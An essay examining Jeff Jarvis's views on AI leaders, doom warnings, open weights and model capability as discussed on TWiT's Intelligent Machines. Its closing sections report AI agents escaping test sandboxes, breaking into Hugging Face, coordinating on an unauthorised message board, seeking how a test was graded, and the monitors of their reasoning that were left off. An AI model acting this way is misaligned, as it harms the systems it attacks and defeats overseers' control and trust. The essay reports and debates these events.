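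The programme kept returning to Altman in 2026. According to the machine-made summary in StationLM's *Happy Hamburgers Towing Timmy To The Sea* (2026), episode 868, on 29 April, covered a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had missed growth targets and that Altman was at odds with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over spending on computing power. StationLM's transcript does not identify the speakers, so its lines about Altman cannot safely be credited to Jarvis. Jarvis's view of the industry's leaders clearly hardened between 2024 and the glossary, but it is less clear whether he revised his view of Altman in particular.

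### What DeepSeek offered instead

In episode 805, in February 2025, Jarvis welcomed the competition from DeepSeek's R1 and the doubt it cast on the American faith in scale. Laporte cited Altman's recent admission that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed.

If the best AI always needs the most computers, then whoever raises the most money wins, and a man whose talent is raising money ends up in charge. The belief that AI needs this scale also helps anyone who argues that it is so dangerous that only a few careful companies should have it. A capable model that is cheap to train and free to download weakens both arguments. By April 2026, Nirav Patel, the founder of the computer maker Framework, had told the programme that he designed a desktop machine partly so that people could run such models at home, and Laporte had bought one.

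Jarvis is enthusiastic about open weights but overlooks a drawback. If a chatbot turns out to help poisoners, the company running it can withdraw it, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. Jarvis thinks guardrails are mostly futile, so in his view little is lost. Someone who thinks they stop even half of would-be poisoners will see a tradeoff between spreading power and limiting harm.

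### Dario Amodei and the price of a life

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and which he co-founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. In his glossary, Jarvis attacks Amodei over a 2010 guest post for GiveWell, which compares charities. Jarvis takes the passage he criticises from a *New York Times* profile. Amodei had $10,000 to give and was choosing between a partnership against tuberculosis, which mostly helped adults, and a group that helped vaccinate children in African villages. He judged the first more cost-effective, arguing that adults are capable of "deeper and more meaningful experiences", and put an adult's death at "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's. Jarvis comments that Amodei "thinks he can judge which humans are more valuable", and calls this the bridge from utilitarianism and longtermism to eugenics.

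The first half of the charge is fair, because Amodei did rank deaths. His reason is uncomfortable. If a capacity for deep experience makes a death worse, someone could use the same reasoning to rank the deaths of adults, and people with severe mental disabilities would rank low. Critics of utilitarianism have made that objection for decades, and Amodei can expect to hear it given his great influence over a powerful technology.

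The second half is unfair, judging by the words Jarvis quotes. Eugenics means controlling who has children in order to change a population's inherited traits, and nothing in the passage concerns heredity or breeding. The passage isn't an example of longtermism either. Amodei was choosing between two groups of poor people who were alive in 2010, and Jarvis accuses longtermists of ignoring just this kind of present suffering. Anyone with a limited sum to give has to make a comparison like this, and sending the money to the children would also have implied a ranking. Health officials routinely made such comparisons. At the time, the World Health Organization gave a year of young adult life more weight than a year of infancy in its estimates of the burden of disease, a practice it later dropped.

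### Elon Musk

Jarvis is least restrained about Elon Musk, whom the glossary calls a "cultist extraordinaire" and whose Cybertruck it calls a "punchline-on-wheels". He mostly mocks Musk's plans for brain chips and humanoid robots, but Musk's record is a stronger argument against him than the jokes. Musk may have been frightened of AI throughout, but his warnings never kept him out of the AI business for long. He co-founded OpenAI with Altman, largely to prevent Google from dominating AI, as Laporte recalled in the Hao interview. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and that July he announced his own AI company. By April 2026 he was testifying against OpenAI in court.

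### Are the warnings a bid for power?

In the glossary, Jarvis argues against the warnings by pointing to what the people giving them ask for next. He thinks the company leaders want "unfettered control" of the technology and the effective altruists around them want a larger share of everyone's money to invest.

In September 2026 several writers made versions of this argument. Amodei had told an interviewer that the industry had lied about the risks for too long and that "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that such warnings present the speaker's work as supremely important and deserving of unprecedented investment. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that a choice between apocalypse and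 redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, was more concerned that the people building AI would decide how it is governed. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the industry had imposed.

The financial version of the argument got some support the next month. On 28 October, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, Jarvis and Martineau hosted an episode whose rundown included a *Wall Street Journal* piece headed "The Bull Case for AI Armageddon". TWiT's *Ghosting Meta Muse* (2026) summarised the piece as proposing that a 10% chance of extinction might be a 90% win for an investor's portfolio. This suggests that fear of AI can be compatible with a high share price. The dangers described in Anthropic's share prospectus are weaker evidence, because American law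 requires companies to tell buyers about material risks.

Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the rationalist movement that Jarvis attacks, thinks all these stories are "clearly false". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher. The survey is good evidence that companies did not invent the worry, and it counts heavily against Ball's claim. It is weak evidence that the danger is real, because researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

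Alexander also points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This makes it hard to believe that he invented the fear to sell a product. But he could still have wanted power. A founder who believes that somebody will build a dangerous machine has a strong reason to want to build it first, which is close to the motive Hao described. Jarvis's account of a man who warns of doom and therefore claims control is more plausible if the man is sincere.

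Warnings from the people with the least to gain are harder for Jarvis to explain. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). In October Yoshua Bengio went further in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, told an audience in Toronto in November that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control, according to *Forbes Australia*. None is entirely without an interest. Bengio now leads a non-profit that works on safer AI and needs donors, and a dramatic resignation brings attention. But someone promoting Anthropic would be unlikely to accuse it of irresponsibility or urge its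 most careful staff to quit.

Amodei's call to slow down could be sincere and still be useful to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would lose customers to its rivals, so a chief executive who is sincerely afraid would ask every company to slow down together. But a joint slowdown would also tend to keep Anthropic near the top and make it harder for a newcomer like DeepSeek to compete. Fear and calculation would lead Amodei to say the same thing, and he could be acting from both. His willingness to accept rules that burden Anthropic more than its competitors, or inspectors Anthropic doesn't choose, would be better evidence of his motives than his tone in an interview.

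Jarvis's suspicion therefore doesn't fully support the conclusion he draws from it. If a warning benefits the speaker, that is a reason to keep the speaker from writing the rules. This is Stoller's point, and it holds whether or not the danger is real. But the benefit gives us no reason to think the danger is imaginary, especially when people who have left the companies describe the same danger.

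## Where co-hosts and guests disagree with Jarvis

The arguments with Jarvis are mostly about the technology. Laporte thinks AI is more capable than Jarvis does and is more willing to let a government control it. Nobody on the regular panel defends the heads of AI companies for long, so Jarvis meets little resistance when he questions their motives.

### Laporte, Martineau and Elgan

Leo Laporte is the most impressed of the regulars. In episode 865, on 8 April 2026, he said the world had changed for him the previous November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and what had been a "fun toy" became impressive (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 865 transcript*, 2026). Progress now felt exponential to him. He suspected that Anthropic was using Claude to develop Claude, and Kurzweil had long expected that kind of self-improvement to speed everything up. Laporte was also uneasy, and said he hoped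 the result would not be "a weird dystopia".

Laporte and Jarvis agree about open weights. In July 2026 Dean Ball, who had just joined OpenAI as a strategist, warned that free Chinese models would scare off the investors American labs need, and called this communism. In TWiT's transcript of episode 880, Laporte answers that Microsoft once called Linux a cancer and still makes plenty of money from Windows. Jarvis compares free models to online classified advertisements, which saved people money. Newspapers lost that money as income, so Jarvis partly concedes Ball's prediction, but he doesn't think anyone owes the labs protection from a market.

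Paris Martineau, the investigative reporter, usually wants to know who profits. In episode 884, Laporte summarised a post in which Dario Amodei argued that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules, and compared formal courts with mob justice. As TWiT records it, Martineau mocked Amodei for offering a choice only between mob justice and letting Anthropic and one rival take "all the money in the world". Jarvis could have said the same, but Martineau is gloomier than he is about the future. She said that when people ask her about the long term, she tells them she doesn't know whether "we're all going to be around in 30" years. She was half joking, and responding to a guest's warning about hackers and the power grid.

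Mike Elgan has filled in for Martineau several times since episode 805, most recently on 1 July 2026, according to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 877 transcript* (2026). He distrusts hype, including hype that Jarvis likes. In episode 805 he said that the $5.6 million training cost of DeepSeek's model left out salaries, research and hardware, and put the true figure between $500 million and $1.6 billion. Jarvis replied that the hype had done some good even if it was nonsense, and Elgan agreed. They disagree more about whether society will cope with AI. Elgan objected to Kass that companies don't fix harms they profit from, and that objection also applies to Jarvis's belief that mankind will figure things out.

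### How capable is AI?

Jarvis took his test for human intelligence from Yann LeCun, who argues that a system trained mostly on text doesn't learn how objects behave, which a cat learns by living among them. Kass said LeCun had "died on this hill". Kass also said he didn't think a cat could make a video. According to TWiT's transcript of episode 805, Elgan answered that an AI robot couldn't play with a ball of string. Kass said somebody could program one to do it. Elgan replied that it would only be simulating play and asked whether it would have any fun. This moved the argument from ability to experience, but Jarvis's test requires a machine to know what a ball is, not to enjoy it.

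Somebody on the panel, most likely Laporte, predicted that Jarvis would one day have to admit he was wrong. Five weeks later Jarvis had a chance to argue this with Ray Kurzweil. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript* (2025), Kurzweil bases his forecast of AGI by 2029 on a chart of how much computation a dollar buys, which he said had grown about 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939. He first gave that date in 1999. He recalled that Stanford then gathered several hundred experts to examine the forecast, and their consensus was that AGI would take a hundred years. He also claimed that 86% of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 had come true within a year of that date.

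Jarvis asked Kurzweil to define intelligence. Kurzweil called it a way of using limited resources to solve a problem, and said that solving harder problems faster takes more intelligence. By that definition, a machine could be very intelligent without knowing anything about balls. This contradicts what Jarvis had told Kass, but Jarvis didn't pursue it and instead asked what Kurzweil thought of the press coverage and the public's sudden discovery of ChatGPT. He also didn't challenge the prediction that people will merge with AI, an idea he ridicules in his glossary. Jarvis is often much gentler with guests than in his writing.

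Martineau pressed harder, asking what would stop AGI from wrecking large parts of the economy as companies replaced their workers. Kurzweil answered that people would merge with AI and become smarter. By his own timetable that happens in the 2030s, so it wouldn't help somebody who loses a job to AGI in 2029. Later in the interview he gave a better answer, saying that everyone would need some kind of stipend. Laporte, who was 68, told Kurzweil that he wanted to live another twenty years to see the singularity.

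Kurzweil said people thought chess required great creativity until a computer beat every human player, and then they decided chess wasn't so significant. This argument bears directly on Jarvis's position, though Jarvis named his own test, the ball, in advance and has kept to it, at least on the programme.

In episode 880, Laporte reported that Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a certain kind of algebraic transformation can be reversed. He cited *New Scientist*, which had called it the hardest mathematical problem AI had yet solved, and thought the result proved that AI could do creative work. Martineau was less surprised, and said people had expected early on that language models would be good at this sort of thing. According to TWiT, the guest, AI commentator Nate B. Jones, thought the leading American models were better than Chinese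 ones at unusual problems, while Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, was strongest at everyday work such as building websites.

This result makes LeCun's cat comparison a poor guide to what AI can do. Anyone who took the comparison to mean that AI was generally weak would have been badly wrong within two years. Jarvis never said that AI would fail at mathematics, so the result doesn't refute him.

Jarvis found some support in more ordinary work. He brought up a video Jones had made about his wife's website, in which the main model had misquoted her, and asked why a model doesn't come with its own checks. Jones compared models to employees. He said nobody expects a writer to edit and review their own work, so he has a second model check the first one's work. The misquotation is a reason not to trust a model working alone, but a model can misquote somebody for reasons unrelated to understanding physical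 objects.

Jarvis can still reasonably say that AI may lack something a child has, since a result in algebra doesn't show that a machine knows what a ball is. It is harder for him to argue that this gap should reassure anyone, because a system doesn't need to understand what a ball is to find a security flaw in a bank's software.

### Who should control a dangerous model?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The company gave it to a group of large firms, including Apple and Google, so they could fix their products first. On the programme the next day, Laporte read out some of Anthropic's results. Mythos had found more than a thousand severe flaws, one of them 27 years old. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced a working attack 181 times, while Anthropic's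 previous best model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

The guest was Daniel Miessler, who has worked in computer security for 24 years. Jarvis asked him whether Anthropic had trained Mythos to break into things, or whether any model that powerful would have the same skill. Miessler said that it was just a regular model, and that "cybersecurity is just work". Although he dismisses p(doom) as boasting, Jarvis concluded that once DeepSeek or Google had an equally strong model, it would be as good at breaking into things, and cybersecurity would be "borked permanently".

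The panel then argued over who should have such a model. Laporte said it was too dangerous for one company to control. Martineau said it might also be too dangerous to share widely, since "every yokel" with a chatbot could then launch a sophisticated attack. Miessler agreed with both but thought wide access was worse. He also worried about how a frightened government might react. If a strange smell emptied an apartment building and somebody found that an AI model was involved, he said, the government might seize OpenAI and Anthropic and outlaw open-source AI, even if the chemical turned out to be harmless ammonia.

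Laporte didn't share that fear of government in principle. He said he would normally applaud it for stepping in, though America had "a little bit of a different kind of government right now". He wanted the people to control Mythos. Jarvis mocked the idea by comparing Mythos to a printing press: "The Pope must own this. No one else can use it."

Jarvis's joke is good but unfair, because Laporte had asked for control by the public, and the public didn't elect the Pope to run printing. Jarvis made a stronger point a moment later, when he said that China would want its own Mythos. The model was "controlled for now", he said, but once it got out or somebody caught up, "there's no cyber security anymore". Miessler was a little more hopeful. He expected constant attacks to force anything badly protected off the internet, leaving what remained much safer, but he worried about power and water systems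 in the meantime.

If Jarvis thinks control is bound to fail, he can consistently hold that nobody should own the technology and that its spread will be terrible for security. He has some support, since by July Laporte was describing new Chinese open-weight models whose makers rated them only slightly below Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had fitted with filters for general use. But a delay of even a few months is useful if companies use it to fix their software. Anthropic planned to arrange such a delay with Mythos, though Jarvis jokes about the plan as if it were a monopoly. He has even defended something similar, since he reads Perotti's 1470 appeal to the Pope as a request for an editor.

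Martineau raised a different doubt, saying that Anthropic was about to sell shares and might have cherry-picked its examples, though she allowed that it might not have. Miessler trusted Amodei. Jarvis said it was important to hear from the companies that had received Mythos, but noted that they would be reluctant to admit how many flaws it had found in their products.

Dan O'Dowd, whose company writes software for military aircraft, made the case against Mythos in episode 884. He said that people had reported 48,000 security flaws to the national database in the past year, while perhaps 20, 30 or 50 had come from Mythos. His comparison is weaker than it sounds, because it sets one new model against every security researcher in the world and leaves out flaws that finders keep secret until they are fixed.

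If Anthropic meant its warning as advertising, the warning seems to have backfired. Jones, whom Jarvis had recommended to Laporte, told the hosts in July that Anthropic had lost control of its launch. Fable was off the market for a time, and when it came back, rivals had strong models too.

Jarvis treated the question of control more seriously in that conversation. He asked Jones what a wise American policy would be. Jones wanted the United States and China to agree on a level of capability above which release would be limited. Jarvis asked whether anyone could measure such a level, and Jones said people had already done it with Fable and Mythos.

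### Agents that act without permission

In one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Mythos got out of a closed computer environment and emailed the researcher, who was eating a sandwich in a park. Laporte and Martineau joked about the sandwich in episode 865. The story was easier to laugh at because Anthropic had told the model to try to escape. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when, without being told to escape, they left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face.

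Laporte began episode 880 by asking Jones how much of the story was hype. Jarvis had already said of OpenAI that "they didn't confess, they bragged". Jones thought the company was presenting an accident as favorably as it could, and Laporte came to call it "an unexpected behavior". Martineau corrected him, pointing out that OpenAI had written two days earlier that it had seen powerful models try to break out when they worked alone for a long time. She was surprised that the company still hadn't told the model to stay put. Jones explained that OpenAI had left off many of the usual restrictions to learn what the model would do, and had relied on outer barriers that turned out to be too weak.

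Jarvis said nobody had told the model not to do it, and asked whether it simply hadn't known there were limits. Jones replied that it "knew enough to have to work around" them. The transcript then attributes to Jarvis a joke in the model's voice: "You told me to make paperclips, I made paperclips."

Jones found some comfort in the fact that the model was only pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it and had not picked a target of its own, such as a nuclear power plant. But Bostrom's paperclip machine also does only what it was told. The thought experiment is frightening because the machine can do harm without malice, and Jarvis's joke captured this better than Jones's reassurance did.

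Jarvis thought guardrails had failed in two opposite ways. OpenAI hadn't anticipated all the guardrails it needed, and when Hugging Face asked American models to help it investigate, their guardrails made them refuse. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, to work through about 17,000 recorded events, which saved it days. The refusals strongly support Jarvis's view, because they show that a rule meant to stop attackers can also hinder the people they attack. OpenAI's failure fits his old argument less well, because that argument was about fools and villains who misuse a general tool, and here no user wanted a break-in.

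He could reply that people were still to blame, and OpenAI's own account supports him. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that, by that account, automated monitors of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but were not running during the test. Expecting this kind of carelessness is a good reason to regulate the laboratories, but a weaker reason to keep treating AI like a printing press, because a press doesn't act on its own when left unattended.

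In July, the hosts spoke as though one model had acted alone. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its investigation on 26 August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to MINT Research's summary, the agents coordinated but also got in one another's way and duplicated work. Jones had compared the break-in to stealing the answers from a teacher's desk, and the panel accepted the comparison, but according to METR the agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was graded.

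In episode 884, a week before METR's report, Jarvis was willing to regulate a machine that acts by itself. O'Dowd described Teslas driving themselves past stopped school buses, and Jarvis said that he had been "screaming about this for quite some time" and couldn't believe that nobody regulated it. He blamed the hubris of Elon Musk, who had decided that a few cameras were enough, and Musk's failings made him want more control over the cars.

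In episode 880, he didn't extend this to OpenAI's agents or withdraw any of his earlier claims. Rogue agents came up again on 7 October, when TWiT's notes for episode 891 listed articles about "swarm chasers", people who respond when AI goes rogue, and about agents that can erase the evidence of what they did. The notes don't include the hosts' opinions. Jarvis's glossary, published in November, suggests he hadn't changed his mind. It presents the paperclip machine as something cultists believe in, four months after he used the same image to describe what OpenAI's agents had just done.
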